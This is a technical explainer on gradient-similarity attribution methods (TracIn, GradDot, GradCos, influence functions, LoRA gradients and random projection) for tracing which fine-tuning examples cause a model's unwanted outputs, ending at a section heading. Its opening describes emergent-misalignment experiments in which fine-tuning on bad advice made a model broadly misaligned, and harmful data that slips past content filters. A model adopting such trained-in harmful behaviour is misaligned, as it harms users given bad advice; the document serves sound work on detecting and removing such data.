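# Gradient-similarity attribution for instruction-tuning and LoRA fine-tuning data

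## What is being scored: fine-tuning examples, gradients and adapters

Gradient-similarity attribution methods estimate which examples in a fine-tuning dataset pushed a language model towards a given output. They are part of training-data attribution, the field that estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general-purpose language model on 100,000 instruction-response pairs. The fine-tuned model follows instructions well, but it now sometimes gives harmful financial or medical advice that the original model would not have given. The developer wants to know which pairs caused the harmful advice.

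Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) produced this situation on purpose in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A second model then rated about 45% of its answers to mostly unrelated questions as misaligned, after rating more than 95% of the original model's answers as aligned. Broadly harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrow bad data is called emergent misalignment. The developer's position is harder than in that experiment, where every training example was bad, because the responsible pairs sit among many good ones and may not look bad. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when no training example looks harmful, and that filters which judge the content of a text often miss such examples. The paper instead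 looks at how each example changes the model.

### The loss and its gradient

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on pairs of prompt and response. For each pair, the model assigns a probability to every token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one), given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, known as the cross-entropy:

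$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $z$ is the pair, $x$ its prompt, $y$ its response of $T$ tokens, and $\theta$ the model's trainable parameters. The prompt's tokens do not count towards the loss. If the model gives every response token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9, it is about 0.11. Low loss on a response means the model is likely to produce it, whether the response is good or bad.

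The per-example gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ is the list of derivatives of this loss, one for each trainable parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. One step of plain gradient descent on $z$, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the size of the step, is

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

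Now suppose the developer takes one of the harmful answers, together with the prompt that drew it out, and computes its loss and gradient as if it were a training example. This is the query, $q$. How much does a step on $z$ change the loss on $q$? For a small step, the change is roughly the gradient of the query's loss multiplied by the movement of the parameters. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, a method for choosing instruction data, begin from this first-order expansion:

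$$\ell(q;\theta') - \ell(q;\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla\ell(q;\theta), \nabla\ell(z;\theta)\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the dot product is positive and a step on $z$ lowers the loss on $q$, making the harmful answer more likely. The dot product is the same in either order, so a step on $q$ would lower the loss on $z$ by the same amount. This holds even if the two texts look nothing alike.

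Suppose a model has only two parameters, the query's gradient is (3, 4) and the training example's gradient is (4, 3). The dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so with a learning rate of 0.01, one step on the example lowers the query's loss by about 0.24. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the gradients' lengths, here 5 × 5, which gives 24/25 = 0.96. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and is 0 for perpendicular ones. If the example's gradient were ten times smaller, (0.4, 0.3), the dot product would drop to 2.4, but the cosine similarity would stay at 0.96.

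The dot product is closer than the cosine to the actual effect of a step, since a larger gradient moves the parameters further. But Xia and colleagues found that short responses tend to have larger gradients when the loss is averaged over tokens, which makes a ranking by dot product favor short examples, so they use the cosine.

A gradient-similarity method gives each training example a score for a given query. In this report, a positive score always means that training on the example makes the query output more likely. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls examples proponents if their influence is positive, meaning that it improves some measure of quality, and opponents if it is negative. When the query is a piece of harmful advice, "improvement" means a lower loss on that advice, so the proponents are the examples suspected of contributing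 to it.

This describes a single small step at one point in training. A real run takes thousands of steps, usually in batches and with an optimizer that rescales the gradient, and the gradients change as the parameters do. TracIn, the oldest of the methods discussed here, accounts for the changing gradients by summing dot products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at different points in the run.

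### Why adapters make this affordable

Attribution requires a separate gradient for every example, often stored for later use, while ordinary training needs only one per batch and can discard it after the step. At two bytes per number, the full gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so storing gradients for the developer's 100,000 pairs would take 1.4 petabytes for a single checkpoint.

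Many developers do not train all of a model's parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's existing weights and trains only a small addition to selected layers. The addition is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while two rank-8 matrices whose product has the same shape have 65,536 in total. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000, and in one configuration the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

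Since the frozen weights do not change, the per-example gradient covers only the adapter. For Llama-2-7B, Xia and colleagues put its size at less than 2% of the model's, which would reduce the developer's 1.4 petabytes to below 28 terabytes before any compression. If the developer fine-tuned with LoRA, this gradient covers every weight that fine-tuning could have changed. It is only a substitute for the full gradient when all of the model's weights were trainable.

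Compressing gradients can provide much of the same benefit without an adapter. Reddy and colleagues reduced the gradients of ordinary weights to a few dozen numbers per layer, using only the last four blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Either method could easily handle a dataset the size of the developer's.

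### Two uses of a score

Selection means choosing training examples to improve a particular ability. The query is a small set of outputs the developer wants more of. Xia and colleagues took a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples, scored each against a handful of examples of a target task, and trained on the top 5%. The test is how well the resulting model does on held-out questions from the same task. Selection happens before the final model is trained, and it does no harm if the ranking misses a thousand other examples that would have worked just as well.

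Diagnosis means finding which of the examples a model was trained on caused a behaviour that the developer did not want. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the problem as ranking training examples by their responsibility for an undesirable response to a given prompt. A ranking that misses half of the responsible examples may be of little use to a developer who wants to delete them and retrain. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, lists both debugging and dataset curation as applications of the same tools, though whether one score can serve both purposes is an open question.

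### The influence function

A natural way to define a training example's responsibility is by how the loss on the query changes when the model is retrained from the start without that example. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe this leave-one-out approach as the basic retraining method. Scoring every example this way would take the developer 100,000 training runs, which at an hour each comes to more than eleven years.

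The influence function is an estimate of that change without the retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it from robust statistics into modern machine learning. Instead of removing an example, imagine giving it slightly more weight in the training loss and letting the parameters settle at their new best values. The rate at which the query's loss changes with that extra weight has a closed form. With the sign turned round, so that positive again means "makes the query more likely", it is

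$$\nabla\ell(q;\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

Removing an example from a dataset of $n$ examples reduces its weight from $1/n$ to zero, so a linear extrapolation predicts the effect of leaving it out. The formula is the earlier dot product with the inverse of the Hessian $H$ inserted. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, with an entry for every pair of parameters, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In directions where the loss curves sharply, the other training examples keep any one example from moving the parameters far, while in nearly flat directions the same gradient moves them much further. Multiplying by the inverse accounts for this by shrinking the sharply curved directions and enlarging the flat ones, which is called curvature correction. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix gives back the plain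 dot product.

The problem is the size of $H$, which has $p^2$ entries for $p$ parameters. Even an adapter with only ten million parameters would have a Hessian of a hundred trillion entries. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting $H$ takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. Every usable version therefore uses an approximation. Koh and Liang compute only the products of the matrix with particular vectors, without writing the matrix down. EK-FAC, a common choice for language models, replaces the matrix with a structured approximation, and DataInf uses a simpler one designed for low-rank adapters.

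The estimate may also be wrong, because its derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point and a model trained to reach it, and neither holds for a fine-tuned language model. Koh and Liang checked the estimate on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image, removed each in turn and retrained, and found that the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. Quirke and colleagues found much weaker agreement for some methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it 400 times and measured how well each method's summed scores predicted the retrained models' losses on 50 test items. The rank correlation was 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar, a compressed influence-function method. It was 0.98 for MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of the training run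 and so requires full control of that run. These results come from only one small model on Wikipedia text, but they are a reason not to treat a single-checkpoint influence score as a measurement of what removing an example would do.

### AUC and the retraining test

Researchers check attribution scores in two main ways. The easier one needs a dataset whose bad examples are already known, usually because the researchers put them there. They then compute the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two bad examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

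That baseline of 0.5 does not depend on how rare the bad examples are, which *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* describes as an advantage. But the measure can mislead the developer when bad examples are rare. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 pairs are bad, and a cut-off catches 90 of them while flagging only 5% of the good ones. The developer would have to inspect about 5,085 pairs, fewer than 2% of them bad. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn against misreading results on imbalanced data in this way in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. Li and colleagues therefore report precision at $k$, the share of truly bad examples among the $k$ highest-scoring ones.

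Another check, the retraining test, takes more compute. Researchers remove, keep or alter the examples that a method ranks highest, train the model again, and measure the behaviour. The test needs a control, which is normally to remove the same number of examples at random. It also needs repeated runs, because two runs on identical data can differ. Paulo and colleagues trained twelve models for each condition, combining four random initializations with three orderings of the data.

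These checks support different claims. A high AUC shows that the bad examples *resemble* the behaviour, meaning that their gradients point the same way as the query's. If training only on the top-ranked examples leads to the behaviour, they can *produce* it. If the behaviour disappears when they are left out of training, removing them *prevents* it. Any one of these can hold without the others. For example, if 500 near-identical pairs all train the same bad behaviour, 50 of them may be enough to produce it, but removing 50 won't prevent it because 450 remain. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

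A good AUC does not guarantee a good result on retraining. Paulo and colleagues mixed bad and good advice in equal parts and compared EK-FAC scores with those of WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether a text is harmful. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for EK-FAC, yet they report that EK-FAC was the better filter. AUC does not measure differences among the bad examples, because the labels treat them all as equally bad. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on half-benign, half-misaligned datasets, in which some misaligned examples produced models with stronger bad traits than others did.

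## TracIn: adding up gradient dot products over checkpoints

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes TracIn, which extends the one-step estimate to a whole training run. The loss on the query falls over the run. Each step uses known training examples, so each part of the fall can be credited to the examples used at that step.

### Crediting each step to its example

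Suppose that every step uses a single example. At step $t$ the model trains on $z_t$, and its parameters move from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. The idealized score, TracInIdeal, adds up the drops in the query's loss over all the steps that used the example $z$:

$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z,q) = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z} \big[\ell(q;\theta_t) - \ell(q;\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

A step that raises the query's loss counts as a negative drop. Examples with positive totals are called the query's proponents, and those with negative totals are called its opponents. Pruthi and colleagues preferred these terms to Koh and Liang's "helpful" and "harmful".

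The scores of all the training examples add up to exactly the total change in the query's loss:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{TracInIdeal}(z_i,q) = \ell(q;\theta_0) - \ell(q;\theta_T)$$

The examples' scores sum to the total drop in loss because every intermediate loss appears twice, once as the end of a step and once as the start of the next, and cancels. For example, if the query's loss is 2.0 before fine-tuning, and three steps on examples P, Q and P again take it to 1.7, 1.8 and 1.2, then P gets 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and Q gets −0.1. These sum to 0.8, the total drop from 2.0 to 1.2. The calculation so far is exact and does not require training to have reached a minimum.

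It is also nearly useless in practice, because it requires measuring the query's loss before and after every step, which means knowing the query before training starts. The developer with the harmful medical advice could not have used it, because they discovered the advice only after the run had ended.

### Small steps, plain SGD and shared batches

TracIn therefore replaces the measured drop with the dot-product estimate introduced earlier, now with a learning rate that can vary from step to step:

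$$\ell(q;\theta_t) - \ell(q;\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\,\langle \nabla\ell(q;\theta_t), \nabla\ell(z_t;\theta_t)\rangle$$

The estimate is accurate only for small steps. Its error grows with the square of the distance the parameters move, so halving the learning rate halves the estimate but cuts the error to about a quarter.

It also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step changes the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(z_t;\theta_t)$. Most language models are trained with the Adam optimizer, which rescales the gradient of each parameter, so this formula is wrong for them. The same kind of estimate is still possible with a different formula for the change, which LESS provides for Adam.

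Real training also processes examples in batches. When 16 examples move the parameters together, there is one drop in the query's loss and no obvious way to divide it among them. The gradient estimate can be divided, because the gradient of a batch is the average of its members' gradients, so the estimate is a sum with one term per example. In a batch of $b$ examples each term carries a factor of $1/b$, and adding up an example's terms over every batch $B_t$ that contained it gives the score that Pruthi and colleagues call TracIn:

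$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\eta_t\,\langle \nabla\ell(q;\theta_t), \nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\rangle$$

One example in a batch can have a large positive term while another has a negative one, so the factor does not divide the credit equally among the batch's examples.

### From every step to a few checkpoints

The formula still calls for the parameters at every step, and nobody stores ten thousand copies of a model. Most runs do save a few checkpoints. TracInCP, the version in practical use, works from those, at the price of two more assumptions: that training visits each example exactly once between one checkpoint and the next, and that the learning rate stays constant in between. It then stands in for the parameters at the moment of the visit with those at the next saved checkpoint. With $k$ checkpoints, the score is

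$$\text{TracInCP}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\langle \nabla\ell(q;\theta_{t_i}), \nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t_i})\rangle$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate in the stretch that ends at checkpoint $i$. The factor $1/b$ has gone. With a fixed batch size it is the same for every example, so leaving it out does not change the ranking.

A developer who saves a checkpoint after each epoch (one full pass through the data) satisfies the one-visit assumption. Pruthi and colleagues often did not, and in one experiment they used a checkpoint from every thirtieth epoch. The assumption is needed only for the scores to add up, approximately, to the total change in loss; without it, they can still rank examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to that total by multiplying each learning rate by the number of steps that the checkpoint represents.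 Its runs of about 1,000 steps have eight checkpoints, so each represents about 125 steps.

TracInCP compares the query with every example at every checkpoint, whether or not training had just used that example. Two identical examples in a dataset therefore always get the same score, whereas under TracInIdeal the one that training reaches first may get most of the total score. TracInCP can also score an example that was never in the training set. Pruthi and colleagues interpret that score as an estimate of the effect the example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint, but they warn that such an example had no part in producing the checkpoints. Choosing new data by gradient similarity depends on interpreting the score as this kind of estimate.

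### A calculation with three examples

In a small example, a model has two parameters, two checkpoints and three training examples, A, B and C. The learning rate is 0.1 at the first checkpoint and 0.05 at the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1) at the first and (0.6, 0.8) at the second.

| Example | Gradient at checkpoint 1 | Rate × dot product | Gradient at checkpoint 2 | Rate × dot product | TracInCP |
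|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 0.125 |
| B | (3, 0) | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | (0.5, 0) | 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 | 0.315 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | 0.1 × −0.5 = −0.05 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.05 × 0 = 0 | −0.05 |

A and B are proponents and C is an opponent. B's score is two and a half times A's, even though A's gradient points in exactly the query's direction at both checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, B's gradient is 45 degrees away from the query's but more than four times as long as A's, and that checkpoint contributes 95% of B's total.

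B deserves its place in the ranking if training on it really did move the model towards the query. But an example that the model finds very surprising has a long gradient whatever the query is, so it can appear near the top or bottom of every list. Pruthi and colleagues saw this with a classifier that sorts Wikipedia articles into 14 categories. Misclassified training articles were strong proponents or opponents of many different queries, so the team filtered those articles out before reading the results. The remaining results made sense. For an article about Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain, which belongs in the office-holder category, the top three opponents were all labelled "artist". Two of them, about a pop singer and a Renaissance poet, also described their subjects as politicians.

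### What the original tests measured

Most of the original evidence concerns self-influence, which is an example's score when the query is the example itself. The dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so self-influence is never negative:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\lVert\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t_i})\rVert^2$$

For A, B and C it is about 0.06, 0.91 and 0.18, so B stands out far more than it did in the ranking for the query. A mislabelled image should stand out in the same way. If an image looks like a cat but is labelled "dog", little else in the data helps the model predict that label, so the model has to learn it mostly from the image itself.

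Pruthi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They first trained a network on the correct labels. For 10% of the images, they then replaced the label with the wrong class that this network rated most likely, so the errors were plausible. Training on the corrupted set lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. They then ranked the training images by self-influence. The first 20% of the TracInCP ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Two earlier methods, the influence function and representer points, found less than 50% in the first 20% of their rankings, and a random ordering would find 20%. Correcting the labels TracInCP found and retraining also raised accuracy more than doing the same with either earlier method.

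The comparison was narrow because all three methods used only the network's last layer. Weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results to weighting them by learning rate, so Pruthi and colleagues considered it reasonable to leave the learning rate out when convenient.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the model was small enough to track every training step. For 100 test images, the changes in loss that the dot products predicted for each update had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. This is good evidence for the small-step approximation in a network of 240,000 parameters, but it doesn't show whether the examples with the highest totals were responsible for any particular model behavior.

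These experiments matter more as history of the method than as evidence for using it on a fine-tuned language model. They used image classifiers, and ranking by self-influence never compares two different examples. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) also distinguishes self-influence, which it treats as a proxy for memorization, from "cross-influence", the score between different examples, which it uses to measure how training on one carries over to another. The developer's problem involves only cross-influence.

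### Why late checkpoints carry less information

Checkpoints from different parts of a run can rank examples differently. On CIFAR-10, the top tenth of the ranking at the 30th epoch contained more mislabelled deer and frogs, while trucks were more prominent at the 150th, probably because the network learns different classes at different times.

Late checkpoints also add less to the score, because both gradients in the dot product are small once the loss has flattened out. If each gradient shrinks to a tenth of its former length, their product falls to a hundredth, and the learning rate has usually fallen too. On MNIST, scores from one mid-run checkpoint agreed better with the full step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint did. Pruthi and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, with more where it falls faster and none from the very start, where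 it fluctuates. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) uses three checkpoints, each marking a substantial drop in validation loss.

For language models the effect has an exact form. Yu and colleagues show that, for a token to which the model assigns probability $p$, the cross-entropy gradient equals another gradient multiplied by $1-p$:

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

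The loss on the right is the negative log-odds, and its gradient does not have to vanish as the model becomes certain. The factor $1-p$, however, falls from 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5 to 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. This makes diagnosis harder, because an example that taught the model a harmful phrase may have almost no gradient left at the end of training if the model can now reproduce the phrase confidently.

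Even with eight checkpoints, TracIn missed most of the training documents responsible for a model's answers in an experiment by Yu and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, with LoRA on documents about invented functions, each of which always returns the same invented value. They then asked for the value in a wording that no document contained. Because the facts are fictitious, only the documents about a given function could have taught the model its value. For a function with 50 such documents, they measured the share of those documents that ranked in the top 50. TracIn stayed below 0.35, which is still better than chance, at about 0.02. BM25, a keyword search that uses no gradients, did well throughout because the function's name appears in both the question and the right documents.

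The problem came largely from how the documents' gradients were combined. Yu and colleagues switched to the negative log-odds and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document, because the few tokens that state the fact are otherwise outweighed by hundreds that don't. With both changes, a version of TracIn that works on compressed gradients found nearly all the right documents. But their queries have one-token answers. A tendency to give bad medical advice may not be concentrated in a few tokens of each training response, so the same changes might help less in that case.

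### Using only the last checkpoint: GradDot and GradCos

Each checkpoint requires another pass over the whole dataset. In tests by Yu and colleagues, scoring 5,000 documents against 200 queries at eight checkpoints took about 28 hours on one A100 GPU, using uncompressed gradients for a 130-million-parameter adapter. At that rate, scoring the developer's 100,000 pairs would take more than three weeks. Many developers also have only the final model, not the earlier checkpoints.

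The usual shortcut is to take the dot product at the last checkpoint alone. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, call this GradDot. With only one checkpoint, the learning rate is the same for every example, so omitting it doesn't change the ranking. In the calculation above, GradDot gives A a score of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0. A now ranks above B because GradDot leaves out the early step that gave B nearly all its credit, and C's score of 0 no longer marks it as an opponent.

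GradDot also measures something different from TracIn. A dot product at a single checkpoint estimates the effect of taking one more step on the example from that checkpoint, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) interprets its checkpoint scores this way. At the final checkpoint, that step would come after training has ended. An example may have changed the model a lot in the first hundred steps even if one more step on it would now have no effect.

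GradCos uses the cosine similarity at the last checkpoint instead of the dot product because, as Isonuma and Titov explain, the dot product overestimates the influence of a few outliers with very large gradients. A now scores 1, B 0.6 and C 0. But GradCos ignores how far an example moves the model.

One can normalize and still use the earlier checkpoints by taking the cosine at each checkpoint and summing the cosines, weighted by learning rate. For A, B and C this gives 0.15, 0.10 and −0.03, which puts A ahead of B and keeps C as an opponent. LESS uses a sum of this kind. The literature uses the method names loosely. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), for instance, uses "TracIn" for the cosine similarity between a training example's gradient and the average gradient of a validation set, after one epoch of warmup. A result reported for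 "TracIn" may therefore come from a method much closer to GradCos.

Isonuma and Titov compared the three scores with retraining, though for whole datasets rather than single examples. They fine-tuned T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of four small synthetic datasets. Two contained the same task as the query, and two contained an unrelated task. In each pair, only one dataset used the query's answer format. To get the true influence of a dataset, they trained again without it for the same number of steps and measured the loss on the query task. They did this for two such mixtures. In both, retraining showed that the two datasets with the query's task had the most influence, and the one that also used the query's answer format ranked first.

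GradCos reproduced that order at the top in both mixtures. TracIn ranked the two relevant datasets above the others but in the wrong order. GradDot made the same mistake in one mixture, and in the other it ranked the most important dataset slightly below an unrelated one. So the full sum did better than its last term alone, and normalizing that last term did better still. Eight datasets of 256 examples each are too few to settle which method is best, but the result suggests that gradient size can distort a ranking more than leaving out the earlier checkpoints does.

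### An account of one run

B's score of 0.315 estimates how much the steps on B lowered the query's loss during this run. The loss would not necessarily have ended up 0.315 higher without B, because each step starts from the parameters left by the earlier ones, so removing B changes all the later gradients. Without the early steps on B, the query's loss might still be high at the second checkpoint and its gradient larger, in which case A would contribute more and make up part of the difference. B could also have moved the model to a point from which other examples moved it further towards the harmful answer, in which case removing B would raise the final loss by more than 0.315.

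Pruthi and colleagues see this as a difference in purpose between TracIn and the influence function, which estimates the effect of removing an example and retraining. They consider the influence function's approach worse when a dataset contains duplicates or near-duplicates, because removing one of them is likely to change nothing. TracIn credits each copy for the training steps that used it.

That is a reasonable way to divide the credit when explaining what happened, but it is less useful to a developer deciding what to delete. The developer has to train the model without B to learn what it would have been like.

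## Gradients of a low-rank adapter and how they are compressed

With LoRA, the per-example gradients that TracIn and its variants need have fewer entries, but they depend on the adapter's two matrices, whose scale is partly arbitrary. These gradients are still too big to store for a large dataset, so most methods compress them further.

### The gradient of each matrix

In each adapted layer, LoRA trains the matrices $B$ and $A$ in

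$$W = W_0 + sBA$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen weight matrix and $s$ is a constant that the developer sets before training. (From here on, $A$ and $B$ are matrices, not the training examples of the earlier calculation.) For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and rank 8, $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns.

Let $G$ be the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the full matrix $W$. If $B$ changes by a small amount $dB$ and $A$ by $dA$, then $W$ changes by $s(dB\,A + B\,dA)$, and the loss changes by the dot product of $G$ with that matrix. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) collects the terms in $dB$ and $dA$ in this way to get the two gradients:

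$$\nabla_B\ell = s\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_A\ell = s\,B^{\top} G$$

The dot product between a query $q$ and a training example $z$ is then a sum of two parts, one for each matrix:

$$s^2\langle G_qA^{\top},\, G_zA^{\top}\rangle + s^2\langle B^{\top}G_q,\, B^{\top}G_z\rangle$$

An adapter score therefore compares the full gradients only after $A$ has reduced one side of them and $B$ the other. If two examples' full gradients differ only in directions that both matrices filter out, the examples get identical scores. Identical scores are correct for a LoRA run, because a small adapter step cannot move the weights in those directions, but they lose information if the developer trained all the weights.

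### What happens when B is zero

Standard LoRA starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so that the new adapter has no effect on the model. The gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor, so it is zero for every example at the first step. That step changes only $B$, and $A$ receives a gradient once $B$ is nonzero. A score computed on a fresh adapter therefore contains only the first part of the sum, which compares full gradients after multiplying them by the random matrix $A$.

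Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* that this zero can distort an experiment. They trained a small share of an adapter's parameters on five tasks in turn and measured how much the model forgot. Choosing the parameters with the largest initial gradients always selects from $B$, while a random choice normally draws from both matrices, so a difference in forgetting could come from the matrix rather than the selection method. They therefore made both methods pick 10% of $B$. On Qwen2.5-3B, the loss on earlier tasks rose by an average of 0.29 with the random choice and 0.45 with the gradient-based one, and the random choice did better in all seven runs.

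That experiment selected parameters rather than training examples, so it is relevant to attribution only for the zero gradient itself. How much the missing half of the gradient harms a ranking of examples has so far been inferred only from derivation. LESS avoids the problem because its warmup run moves $B$ away from zero before scoring.

### The same adapter written in two ways

Doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ leaves the product $BA$ unchanged, so the model gives exactly the same outputs. But the gradient for $B$ halves, because it contains $A$, and the gradient for $A$ doubles. If $b$ and $a$ are the parts of a score that come from $B$ and $A$, multiplying $B$ by $c$ and dividing $A$ by $c$ changes the score from $b + a$ to

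$$\frac{b}{c^2} + c^2 a$$

Suppose one training example's score gets 3 from $B$ and 1 from $A$, and another's gets 1 from $B$ and 2 from $A$. The scores are 4 and 3. Setting $c = 2$ divides the $B$ part by 4 and multiplies the $A$ part by 4, so the scores become 4.75 and 8.25 and the ranking reverses. A third example, with 2 from $B$ and −1 from $A$, goes from a score of 1 to −3.5. It changes from a proponent to an opponent of the same output, although the model is the same.

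Cosine similarity does not solve this, because the rescaling also changes how much each matrix contributes to the gradient's length. As $c$ grows, the cosine approaches the cosine of the $A$ parts alone. Taking a separate cosine for each matrix would cancel the rescaling, but not the more general rewriting in *LoRA-TSD* (2026), where an invertible matrix mixes the adapter's $r$ components and its inverse undoes the mixing.

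Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested how such rewriting affects other measurements. In 66 tests on the attention layers of text classifiers, rescaling pairs of weight matrices left every predicted label unchanged, but typically only one of the three attention heads with the largest gradients stayed in the top three. Private training shortens any per-example gradient above a set length, and the rescaling changed whether the gradient was shortened for a median of 20.8% of examples. Six trained LoRA adapters showed the same kind of dependence on how the weights are written. The reversal above follows from the formulas, but Kim measured the size of gradients rather than dot products between a training example and a query, so these experiments do not show how often it would happen in a real dataset.

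Training also depends on how the adapter's matrices are scaled. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) shows that gradient descent and Adam take different steps when the same adapter has differently scaled matrices. A dot product computed at the scale the matrices had during the training run estimates the effect of a plain gradient step from that point. Problems arise if someone refactors the adapter before scoring it, or treats the score as a property of the model's behaviour alone.

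One way around this is to compare quantities that do not depend on the choice of factors. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares the products $BA$ of whole fine-tuned models. The equivalent for single examples is to compare the full gradients $G$, which brings back the problem of size. It removes the adapter's ambiguity but not all of the network's, since Kim's attention layers have the same freedom in their ordinary weights.

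### Random projection

An adapter with 100 million parameters has a gradient of 200 megabytes at two bytes per number. Random projection shortens a gradient $g$ of $P$ numbers to $d$ numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix $\Pi$:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\Pi^{\top} g$$

In LESS, every entry of $\Pi$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so each of the $d$ numbers is the sum of all the gradient's entries with random signs. If two gradients are projected with the same matrix, entries at the same position get the same sign, so the signs cancel when they are multiplied. All the other products keep a random sign and average out to zero. Each of the $d$ positions therefore gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the original dot product, and averaging these estimates reduces the noise. For two nearly perpendicular gradients of length 1, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.011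 when $d$ is 8,192.

By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, roughly $8\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions are enough to keep the squared distances between all pairs of $n$ vectors within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. This number does not depend on the original length $P$, so a larger model does not need a longer projection. With 270,000 examples and 8,192 dimensions, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.11. The guarantee on distances also limits the error in dot products, in proportion to the lengths of the gradients.

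The guarantee covers only the compression. If the original gradients rank the wrong example first, an accurate projection will too. The projection may also change the order of examples whose cosines differ by less than about 0.01. This hardly affects the choice of a top 5%, but it could matter to a developer looking for a handful of responsible pairs.

Xia and colleagues projected the adapter gradients of about 270,000 examples at four checkpoints to 8,192 numbers each. If each number takes two bytes, the store comes to

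$$270{,}000 \times 4 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \approx 17.7 \text{ billion bytes}$$

or 17.7 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The developer's 100,000 pairs would need about 1.6 gigabytes per checkpoint, compared with up to 28 terabytes for uncompressed adapter gradients.

Computing the projection is harder than storing its results. For a gradient of 100 million numbers, $\Pi$ has 819 billion entries, so Xia and colleagues used an implementation that does not need to hold the matrix in memory. *Influcoder* (2026) projects its adapter gradients with CountSketch, which takes less computation. CountSketch adds each gradient entry, with a random sign, to one randomly chosen total, so it handles each entry once instead of thousands of times.

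### Projecting both sides of a layer

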